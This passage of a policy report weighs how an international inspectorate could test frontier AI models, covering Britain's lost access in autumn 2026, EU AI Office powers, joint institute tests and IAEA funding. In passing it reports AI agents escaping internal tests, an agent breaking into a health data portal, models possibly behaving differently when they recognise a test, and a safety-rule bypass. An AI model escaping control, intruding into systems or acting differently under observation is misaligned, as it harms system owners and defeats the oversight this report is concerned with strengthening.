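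An inspectorate's gap would be wider than that. The lag grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model comes out. Strong open-weight models arrived about every two months in mid-2026, so the wait adds as much as two months. Assuming the developer has a three-month head start, the total gap is 7 to 12 months. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, the frontier's time horizon grows about three- to sixfold in that time. It would grow far more at the shorter doubling times that AISI measured in July.

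The gap matters most when the evaluator has to come up with something new, such as a hard task or a better way to elicit an ability. In one of Bloom's trials, GPT-5 barely elicited a quirk that other models elicited easily, so a tester using it would have reported that the quirk was almost absent. GPT-5 wasn't an old model at the time, which suggests that an evaluator's suitability for the task matters as well as its age.

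EvalBuilder allows a rough comparison of how well open-weight and closed models build tests. When at least one model in a pair was unfamiliar, the substitute tests written by the three open-weight agents ranked the pair correctly 42% of the time on average, compared with 63% for those written by the two closed agents. The difference is large, but it comes from ten tests in all, and one of the closed agents, Claude Opus 4.7, was also among the unfamiliar models the tests had to rank.

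Open-weight models partly make up for this. Nobody can withdraw one after the inspectorate has downloaded it, the inspectorate can train it for its own work, and each run is cheaper. At list prices, AISI estimates that 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with the closed model, a tester could make about 70 with DeepSeek's. The extra runs help with elicitation by trial and error but do little for judgement.

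AISI warns against applying its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag to anything except cyber, and the lag varied even there. DeepSeek's model trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the network test, The Last Ones, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been among the best even then. An evaluator model has to plan and keep working over long stretches, so the network test is probably the better guide. The Decoder reports that a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when British and American government testers had it exploit flaws in the Chrome browser. AISI also made its comparison before any open-weight model had matched the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and the lag could widen if none does so soon.

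Open-weight models' lag behind frontier models may differ more in other fields. Cyber skill depends heavily on writing code, which developers can train models to do on millions of tasks that a computer marks, and open-weight developers have strong commercial reasons to do so. Laboratory biology has less public data and fewer answers that a computer can check, so the lag there could be much longer. It could also be shorter, if the knowledge that matters is in textbooks that are part of every model's training data. Before relying on an open-weight evaluator, an inspectorate would have to measure the lag separately in each field, and also in test-writing and grading.

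## When a state withholds models: Britain, September to October 2026

An inspectorate can have good tests and capable agents but no models to run them on, because developers hold the models and governments have power over developers. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when the American government asked the companies to withhold them. The institute regained access within weeks, but the British minister who announced this would not promise that it would last.

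### Washington's hold before September

The American government had been tightening control over access since the spring. Anthropic released Mythos, its strongest model for finding software flaws, to a select group in April, and British banks wanted it to repair their own systems. On 29 May the Governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model but that access was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", according to CNA's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in mid-July only a few banks in Britain had it, mainly the British arms of American lenders.

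In early June an executive order formalised the practice. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes a voluntary scheme in which the US government previews certain models before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models are covered. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone for 18 days. RUSI says the grounds were national security and a dispute about a way to bypass the models' safety rules.

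The institute's position was still better than the banks'. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, the parliamentary record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A peer replied that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign users.

### Forty-one days

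Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. This was the first time it had left the UK's safety testing institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

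The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about the matter that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Kelly quotes de Zoete as saying that Anthropic had given the model to no organisation outside the United States, and that the institute was talking to the company daily. His main defence, which Mint quotes, was that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". For example, it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

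That defence is sound as long as at least one developer near the frontier supplies its models. Results for GPT-6 Astra give a fair idea of what a model of its generation can do, but they can't show how well the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 work or whether that model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The defence also fails if one government can stop every leading developer from supplying its models, as the American government was trying to do by late September.

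On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met President Trump in New York the same day, on a trip in which he promoted the institute as a leader in AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the part of the White House that coordinates cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

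The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed this the next day. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and partly credited a recent summit where King Charles brought together ministers and technology executives. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. In NDTV Profit's longer version of the interview, he based that confidence on "the conversations we've had", which suggests an informal understanding rather than a binding text.

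### The American reason

A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the government had the same policy for "every new frontier model".

On these terms the United States was asking to go first, and the case for that is strongest with a model such as Mythos 5.1. If a model can find flaws in software that American agencies use, a head start gives the agencies time to repair those flaws before anyone else can use the model to look for them. Officials also had a new reason to worry after Australia disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, as CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes.

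The argument has weaknesses. The institute's staff use closed models on the companies' own servers, so early access doesn't put a copy of the model in foreign hands. The remaining risks are that staff learn about American flaws, or that a model breaks out during a test, which could also happen with American testers. The claim about "every new frontier model" is also hard to reconcile with the institute's access to Fable in June and GPT-6 Astra in August, unless American officials had finished with both models first. Bloomberg called the September request a change of policy.

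The official gave no time limit for the review, so anyone further back in the queue will find it hard to plan. If the institute's American counterpart does the review, the British institute has to wait for a body with about one-eighth of its budget. If the intelligence agencies do it, the wait could be shorter, but outsiders would know even less about how long it takes.

### What the institute missed

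The confirmed loss is one model. The three models of 22 September may have been others, but neither company has confirmed withholding them.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did the institute test it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Had access |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed |

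An exact count is difficult because the British government does not publish one. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The policy probably helps the institute keep companies' trust, but Parliament learns of a refusal only if a journalist reports it.

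Narayan's announcement came 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. At the institute's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, the frontier's time horizon grows by about a fifth in 41 days. At the 45-day doubling time the institute measured in July with large token budgets, the horizon nearly doubles. The true access delay was longer, because Anthropic had the model before launch and the announcement did not itself give the institute access.

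Access has since recovered, at least in part. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reports that Narayan said on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini, which Google had said it would restrict to vetted cybersecurity experts. On 1 December the institute published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security reports that both models ran with their safeguards switched off, so OpenAI had evidently given the institute generous access. The Jakarta Post reports that the institute plans to try other companies' models on the same network, so these results don't show whether it has received Anthropic's newest models.

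The reversal created no right to test models. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that Narayan's speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

### The ordinary terms of early access

Even when no government interferes, developers set the terms of testing. In July, some testers told Axios that they got days instead of weeks, and shared, capped connections. A round of 71 short cyber tasks from the institute, with five attempts each at 50 million tokens, uses up to 17.75 billion tokens. Finishing it in three weeks takes about 600,000 tokens a minute, day and night. Finishing in five days takes about 2.5 million, and a connection shared equally by five testers with the same need must carry more than 12 million. Many attempts stop early, so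 the real need may be several times lower, but a full evaluation has many rounds. Testers could use smaller token budgets, but would then underestimate the newest models most.

Long runs also limit testing, and a faster connection may not help. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a five-day window leaves time for only two runs in a row. A tester who fixed the tools after the first run and tried again would have no time for a third.

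Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, blamed the short windows and limited connections on the fact that companies give access voluntarily. He told Axios that "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He did not describe a tester who had softened a finding, and the British institute has published unwelcome ones. Shortly before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, for example, the institute had reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Anthropic probably did not withhold the new model in retaliation, because no organisation outside the United States received it. But a tester who gets no explanation can't rule out retaliation, and the next tester may write more cautiously for that reason.

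A government institute may well get better terms than the independent testers Axios interviewed. It has more to offer a company, such as advice from intelligence agencies, and a minister can call the chief executive on its behalf. An international inspectorate would have neither advantage unless its member states provided it.

### The models under test

A treaty could settle several of these questions in advance. It could let the host state review a model first, within a fixed number of days. If the limit were 14 days, rather than the 41 Britain waited, the frontier's horizon would grow during the delay by about a quarter at the shortest doubling time and by 7% at a doubling time of 4.7 months. A treaty could also name the inspectors and exempt them from nationality-based controls such as the June directive.

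It could also set the working terms, such as a minimum number of weeks for testing, a dedicated connection, a token rate high enough for long attempts, and a version of each model with its safeguards off. Developers would then no longer decide these terms case by case, provided member states had the legal power to make them comply.

A deadline clause is much weaker against a host state that has decided to withhold a model. Treaties on sensitive technology commonly allow exceptions for national security, which the White House cited to justify its request. A state could also accept the deadline and then breach it, or leave the treaty. The inspectorate couldn't take the model by force, because the model runs on servers in the host state's territory. A treaty could make a refusal visible by obliging the state to tell the other parties in writing which model it is withholding and for how long.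 Britain's Parliament had no such notice in September and relied on reports in the Financial Times and Politico.

Britain solved its problem quickly without a treaty, but this is weak evidence that an inspectorate could do the same. The White House reversed its position 17 days after Politico's report, in response to British lobbying. It was making an exception for a close ally that already had three years of experience with American companies. An inspectorate would have to ask for the same exception for staff from perhaps 20 countries, and the American worry about securing systems before partners see a model grows with the number of partners. If China were a member, ordinary diplomacy would be unlikely to produce the same result.

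The British institute may face a similar problem, because Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Those countries would depend on access that Britain had negotiated for itself, and the American government might object to sharing the institute's findings with them.

### The evaluator model and the computers

The June directive would also have disabled any tester whose agents ran on Fable 5 or Mythos 5. An inspectorate that used one of them as its evaluator model would have lost its evaluator on the same afternoon as the model it was testing. If the peer's figure of 90 minutes is right, many attempts would have stopped partway through. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) draws a similar lesson for power grids and other critical services, since the US government has shown that it can withdraw a powerful model from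 use.

A clause guaranteeing the inspectorate continued use of its evaluator would help if a developer wanted to drop the inspectorate as a customer, or if officials forgot to exempt it from a broad order. The clause would do little in a serious dispute, because a government prepared to break its promise about the models under test would probably break this one too.

Technical measures offer better protection. An inspectorate can accept a wider evaluator gap, keep an open-weight model in reserve on its own machines, and periodically test that its agents still work with it. It could also buy closed models from developers in more than one country, which would reduce the power of any single host state. Harriet Rees, the British finance ministry's "AI champion" for banking, gave similar advice in July, when she urged Britain to build relationships with AI companies in China and France. However,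 the Chinese government could also stop its companies from supplying closed models or publishing new open-weight ones.

At first, computers are a smaller worry than models. A host state could order a company to stop renting computers to the inspectorate, but machines that the inspectorate owns, in a country that has agreed to host them, will keep running through a dispute. A treaty could protect these machines from seizure and commit members to license the sale of new processors. Without new processors the inspectorate would fall behind over a few years, more slowly than if it lost a model, so other members would have time to respond.

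### The money and the gifts

A host state might also be one of the largest contributors to the inspectorate's budget, and could then delay its payments as well as access to its models. A treaty can set each state's share of the budget but can't ensure that states pay it.

Contributions from developers create a different dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's biosecurity initiative credits worth up to £200 million (about $267 million). At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the full amount would pay for roughly 120 test campaigns of the size costed earlier, with fifty rounds at 50 million tokens per attempt. In theory, gifts like this could cover an inspectorate's token bill for years.

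Credits are worth less to a tester than the same amount of money. They buy only the giver's models, so they can't pay salaries or buy software flaws. They also lose their value whenever the giver or its government stops the service. A tester could not have used Anthropic's credits on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 during those 18 days in June. The £200 million figure may also overstate what the companies give up, because running a model costs a company less than it charges.

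A treaty could remove this dependence by banning gifts and having states pay for the tokens, or by requiring developers to supply the models under test for free. The second option would be cheaper for the members and would treat testing as part of the cost of selling a dangerous product. But it would hardly work for the evaluator model, which an inspectorate would want to choose freely and use heavily. If one company supplied the evaluator for free, its model would be grading its competitors' models.

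### Models nobody has announced

Most of these clauses would apply once a developer prepares to release a model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in July that release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests, Axios reports. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test that month. On this view, the British institute's trouble in September concerned only the last part of a much longer delay.

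A treaty could count the time allowed for access from an earlier point, such as when a developer first uses a model for its own research. This might shorten the access delay by months, whereas a deadline on the American review would save weeks. The inspectorate would still have to learn that the model existed. The company would know when it had finished training the model, and its government might know, but an inspectorate with no staff inside the company and no view of its computers would have to rely on what they told it.

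## The EU AI Office and the network of national institutes

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that plan to sell one of the most advanced AI models in the EU to notify the European Commission when they know they are building it, before it is finished. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task and include all frontier models. An international network of ten members, most of them national institutes, also runs joint tests, but it can't compel developers to do anything.

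### What the AI Office can demand

The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can ask developers for documents, obtain access to their models for evaluation and order them to reduce a risk. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Office can also evaluate models that are not yet on sale.

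For a company with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. At Anthropic's annualised revenue in July, that would be about $2 billion, 22 times the British institute's annual budget. The real maximum would be lower, because the fine is based on turnover in the previous financial year and the company is growing fast. The Commission can also take a model off the market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

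If a developer offers commitments to deal with a serious risk, the Commission can also make them legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A promise of regular early access might fit this procedure. Britain, by contrast, has only an informal understanding.

### The first requests

The Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Arabic news site Arab48 reported that the recipients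 included Chinese companies and that the Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, 48 days after the requests went out.

It is unclear whether these requests were binding. Mondaq calls requests under the Act legally binding, but Mätzler notes that the Office titled these "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to the model inside it, but risk a fine if they give a misleading answer. If the same rule applies to models, the Office has so far penalized no one for failing to answer because it had no power to do so.

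The Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' break-ins during the summer, after judging the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. The dispute may be about timing, because the agents broke out during the companies' own tests and the Act mainly regulates models on the market. According to Arab48, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If she is wrong, the Office has little power over a model during the months when a company uses it internally.

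### Has the law brought earlier access?

If a developer's reply is inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. It does not appear to have announced a completed evaluation by early December. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. In the formula max(A, T) + R, the Office has gained power over the access delay, A, but the time it needs to prepare its tests, T, holds it back.

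Britain's institute, which has no legal power over developers, had access to Claude Fable 5 and tested GPT-6 Astra before their release. On this evidence, voluntary agreements have given testers earlier access than legal powers have. The comparison is a little unfair to the Office, whose powers were 30 days old when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without British testing, while the British institute had been working for almost three years. The law may also have had an effect before the Office could enforce it. During the year before August 2026, the Office held technical discussions with developers, and most makers of the most advanced models signed a code of practice on how to comply. Developers made some of their voluntary disclosures that year knowing that fines were coming.

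The Act gives the Office power over developers but none over the American government. If the White House had asked companies in September to keep new models from the AI Office as well as from the British institute, a developer would have had to refuse its own government or risk an EU fine. It could have avoided that choice by not selling the model in the EU, but the Office would then have lost its best threat. An inspectorate under a treaty signed by the United States would be in a better position, at least while the United States complied with the treaty.

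### Staff and money

The AI Office's testing budget is hard to establish. The British institute publishes its annual budget and the number of its technical staff, but there is no similarly clear figure for the people in Brussels who would run the tests. According to the European Commission, the Office has sought contractors through a call for tenders on AI safety, one part of which covers evaluating the safety and security of agents. A scientific panel of 60 experts also makes recommendations and can help decide which models deserve attention, but the Office still needs people to write the tests.

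The American budget is easier to trace. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI for the 2026 financial year, including "up to" $10 million for the center. That wording allows the center to receive less, but the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), signed by members of Congress, treats the $10 million as its allocation.

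NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts the center's current funding at $11 million and proposes $28 million for 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The increase would raise the center's funding from about an eighth of the British institute's present budget to nearly a third. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, $11 million would pay for five test campaigns of fifty rounds at 50 million tokens per attempt, with nothing left for salaries.

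### Three joint exercises

The US center founded the network in November 2024 with institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. Its members have published three joint tests. Belfield's plan for an international agency starts with a network of this kind.

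| Exercise | Models | Languages | First results | Age of models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, reading and general knowledge | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | 20 November 2024 | 4 months |
| Safeguards | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | 10 February 2025 | 7 months (Gemma 2) |
| Agents: fraud, data leaks, hacking | Unnamed | 9 (fraud and leaks) | 17 July 2025 | Unknown |

The first exercise took about two months, and the second produced its first results less than three months after that. The full report on the second came out in June 2025, a year after Gemma 2's release. These delays did no harm, because the members were practising methods on models that anyone could already use. An inspectorate with the same timetable would be much too slow, since frontier models' time horizon on cyber tasks nearly triples in seven months at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

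The first exercise showed how easily careful testers can get different results. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. The three teams shared their code and found that they had set different token limits and extracted the model's answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%.

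Their scores on a reading test differed by more because of differences in elicitation. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The teams in Singapore and Britain used basic instructions, and it scored 77.5 and 73.3 respectively. If a treaty had set a limit of 80 on this test, only the American result would have crossed it. A score is a lower bound on what a model can do, so an inspectorate should normally rely on the highest valid one. But a state whose company faced a restriction could cite the two lower official results to dispute it.

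*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise in full. Members translated about 700 prompts from English into nine other languages. Singapore ran the models, an AI judge marked the answers, and people in each country checked them. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

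Countries with less capacity had less control over the work. Kenya checked the answers in Kiswahili, where the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration", because Singapore built the tools and there is no record that Kenya had direct access to the models. Kenya did more in the third exercise, writing ten fraud tasks and helping to analyse the hacking results. An inspectorate with many members would face the same imbalance, and states that only supply translators may be slow to accept a finding against their interests.

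The third exercise moved from conversation to agents, and agreement became harder. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that two AI judges disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. The human markers also disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent had done anything wrong by sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

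For the hacking part, the AI Office and the British and Australian institutes ran two open models on 119 tasks. This shows that the Office had staff who could run such tests a year before it had the power to demand access to a model. The teams tried budgets of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens and found that almost all the gains came before 1 million. Eight months later, on different tasks, AISI found newer models still gaining at 50 million. A network standard of 2.5 million tokens would have been out of date within a year.

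By February 2026 the members had agreed on some basic principles, such as stating what a test is for and publishing its methods. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists what they had not settled, including what to test first when money is short and how much to reveal about dangerous tests. In July, according to UK AISI, the French institute recommended starting with light tests and running deeper ones only if those find something. That saves money, but light tests with small token budgets are the most likely to miss a model's ability to do long tasks. The Canadian institute recommended openness except about material that could help an attacker, such as cyber tasks and details of weapons.

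NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the United States participates partly to "counter authoritarian influence" and that the center will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. China is not a member and would be unlikely to accept a body that grew out of the network on those terms.

### The Kimi K3 test

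Published weights should solve the access problem, but the British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is not a clear example of this. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, so they must have tested the model before the weights were due, while it ran on servers they did not control.

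UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on one public test with 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so testers could then run the rest themselves.

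In the 41 tasks, a model must exploit flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

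Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of ten attempts, so a test with only a few attempts would probably have missed this success. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. For the American closed models, the testers used versions with the safeguards switched off, which only a developer can provide.

The institutes did all this in a week, without a treaty and apparently without special help from Moonshot. The same approach would work for any model that foreigners can use, including those from states that refuse to join an inspectorate. But it works only after release, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The testers had 11 days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights, after which the model could not be recalled.

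## How states fund a treaty inspectorate: the International Atomic Energy Agency

One government funds the British institute, and the EU funds the AI Office. A treaty inspectorate would have to collect money from many governments, including some whose companies it inspects. The best evidence of how much they would pay, and how reliably, is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which dates from 1957 and has 180 member states. Its *safeguards* are the visits, measurements, seals and cameras it uses to track nuclear material.

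### The budget and who owes it

The agency's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), and members' dues pay for almost all of it. Nuclear verification, which is nearly all safeguards, gets €171.4 million, or 39% of running costs. The rest goes to nuclear power, safety, medicine, farming and administration. By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has €83 million ($91 million) a year, according to Deutsch (2026), *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The body preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty has roughly $130 million a year.

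Members pay for safeguards partly in euros and partly in dollars, for a total of about $186 million at Deutsch's exchange rate. That is a little over twice the British institute's budget. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a Korea Times opinion article by John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two of the agency's heads, and John Carlson, says that some 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks a year. Dividing the safeguards budget by that number gives about $62,000 a check, including the supporting laboratories and analysts.

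The formula for each member's share of the regular budget starts from the scale that the United Nations uses for its own dues, which largely follows national income. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) raises the largest payer's share from 22% to 25% and multiplies most other shares by 0.96 to keep the total at 100%. The agency bills safeguards separately. Poorer members once had a large discount on that part, and one group still pays only 88% of its normal share. Thirty-two other members, mostly richer ones, cover the difference.

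The United States is the largest payer and owes a quarter of the €439.0 million due from members for 2026, or about €110 million. The United States and China together owe 45%, according to The Korea Times, which comes to nearly €200 million. If an AI inspectorate cost $186 million and used the same scale, the United States would owe about $47 million, more than four times what it spends on its own testing center.

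### Budgets that stand still

Since the 1960s the main Western contributors have met as the Geneva Group to restrain the costs of international organisations. The Korea Times traces two policies to the group. Under *zero real growth*, which the group began to press for in the 1980s, a budget rises only with prices. Under *zero nominal growth*, which came later, it doesn't rise at all, so inflation reduces its real value every year.

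The agency has operated under both in the past four years. The table shows the running-cost part of its regular budget as approved by members, except for 2027, which is the agency's draft.

| Year | Running costs (€ million) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 419.3 | Raised to offset part of high inflation |
| 2024 | 430.0 | Zero real growth |
| 2025 | 435.8 | Zero real growth |
| 2026 | 436.1 | Zero nominal growth |
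| 2027 (draft) | 436.1 | Zero nominal growth |

The agency's budget has grown by 4% in four years, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards has reached a record. The agency asked for increases of 3.8% a year for 2026 and 2027 to cover rising costs, but members refused, leaving it €51.0 million short of its request over the two years. It found savings of €4.4 million. By its own estimate of its costs, the 2027 budget would buy about 7% less than the 2025 budget. But nearly half of the 3.8% is a correction on top of forecast inflation, and counting inflation alone, the loss is about 4%.

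Many of the members that accepted the freeze dislike it. The EU (2026) warned the budget committee in May that repeated freezes mean "real cuts" and would eventually affect the agency's work, but supported the 2027 draft "in the spirit of consensus". The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, told the same meeting that the second year without a price adjustment amounted to another 3.8% cut. Members prefer to adopt budgets by consensus, which gives the states that want to pay least a lot of power.

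### Paying late

Members must pay their dues by 1 January, or within 30 days of the agency's request if that is later, but many pay much later. In 2023 late payments caused a cash shortage that the IAEA called unprecedented. The agency collected 97% of the 2024 dues, and members owed €48.8 million at the end of that December, including debts from earlier years. According to the EU, they owed €124.2 million a year later, or 28% of the dues for 2025.

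By June 2026 the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, according to the EU's statement to its governing board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). More than half the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors. The agency was still working in September, so enough money evidently arrived. But an organisation unsure of its funding two months ahead puts off hiring and cancels visits, and the effects of those decisions do not appear in its accounts.

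The agency has little protection against late payment. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind, so a large contributor can be a year and a half in arrears without formal penalty. The Korea Times calls the delays by the United States and China "bullying behaviour" that could influence the agency's priorities, but gives no example of a programme that changed because of them. The agency has proposed a larger cash reserve, equal to a month's budget or about €37 million, which would have covered less than a third of what members owed for 2025.

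The OPCW has the same problem with US funding. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its budget. The United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, and the OPCW had used up its €8 million reserve. Its head told staff that operational activities would pause in December and that plans under review included deployments to Syria, where inspectors had found undeclared weapons. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had judged two such agencies to advance American security. An AI inspectorate could therefore fail to receive US funding even if Washington valued its work.

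### Voluntary money and borrowed experts

States that refuse to raise their dues often give money for the projects they like. In 2024 the agency received €423.3 million in dues and €258.6 million in voluntary contributions, which were down 12% from the year before, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). Donors gave €23.2 million less for help to Ukraine and €10.6 million less for a cancer-care programme, but €6.9 million more for a food programme. We can't tell from these figures whether the need for the work had changed.

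The agency's safeguards depend less on gifts than its other programmes do. It puts the full cost of nuclear verification in 2026 at €223.7 million, and dues cover 77% of that. Dues cover only about 15% of its nuclear security work, which protects material from theft and sabotage. An AI treaty could also limit its inspectorate's reliance on gifts by requiring dues to pay for every test the parties have ordered.

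Salaries make up 74% of the agency's running costs and equipment 4%, so it has little to spend on research. More than 20 members and the European Commission help make up for this through *support programmes*. The United States began the oldest one in 1977. The agency lists what its inspectors need, such as a tamper-proof camera or a better way to measure spent fuel, and each donor chooses which requests to take up. Donors develop the equipment, let inspectors train at their nuclear plants, and lend experts while continuing to pay them. Laboratories in member states also analyse many of the samples that inspectors collect.

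This arrangement has slowed some of the work, because a request waits until a donor takes it up and results from a laboratory abroad can take months. It also favours technologies in which a few rich states are strong. No public evidence shows that a donor has changed a safeguards finding. To guard against this, the agency sends samples to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so that the analysts don't know which state they come from.

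In the 1990s the United Nations had a special commission to disarm Iraq, and governments lent it most of its experts and much of its equipment. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq. The UN replaced the commission that year with a body that employed its own inspectors.

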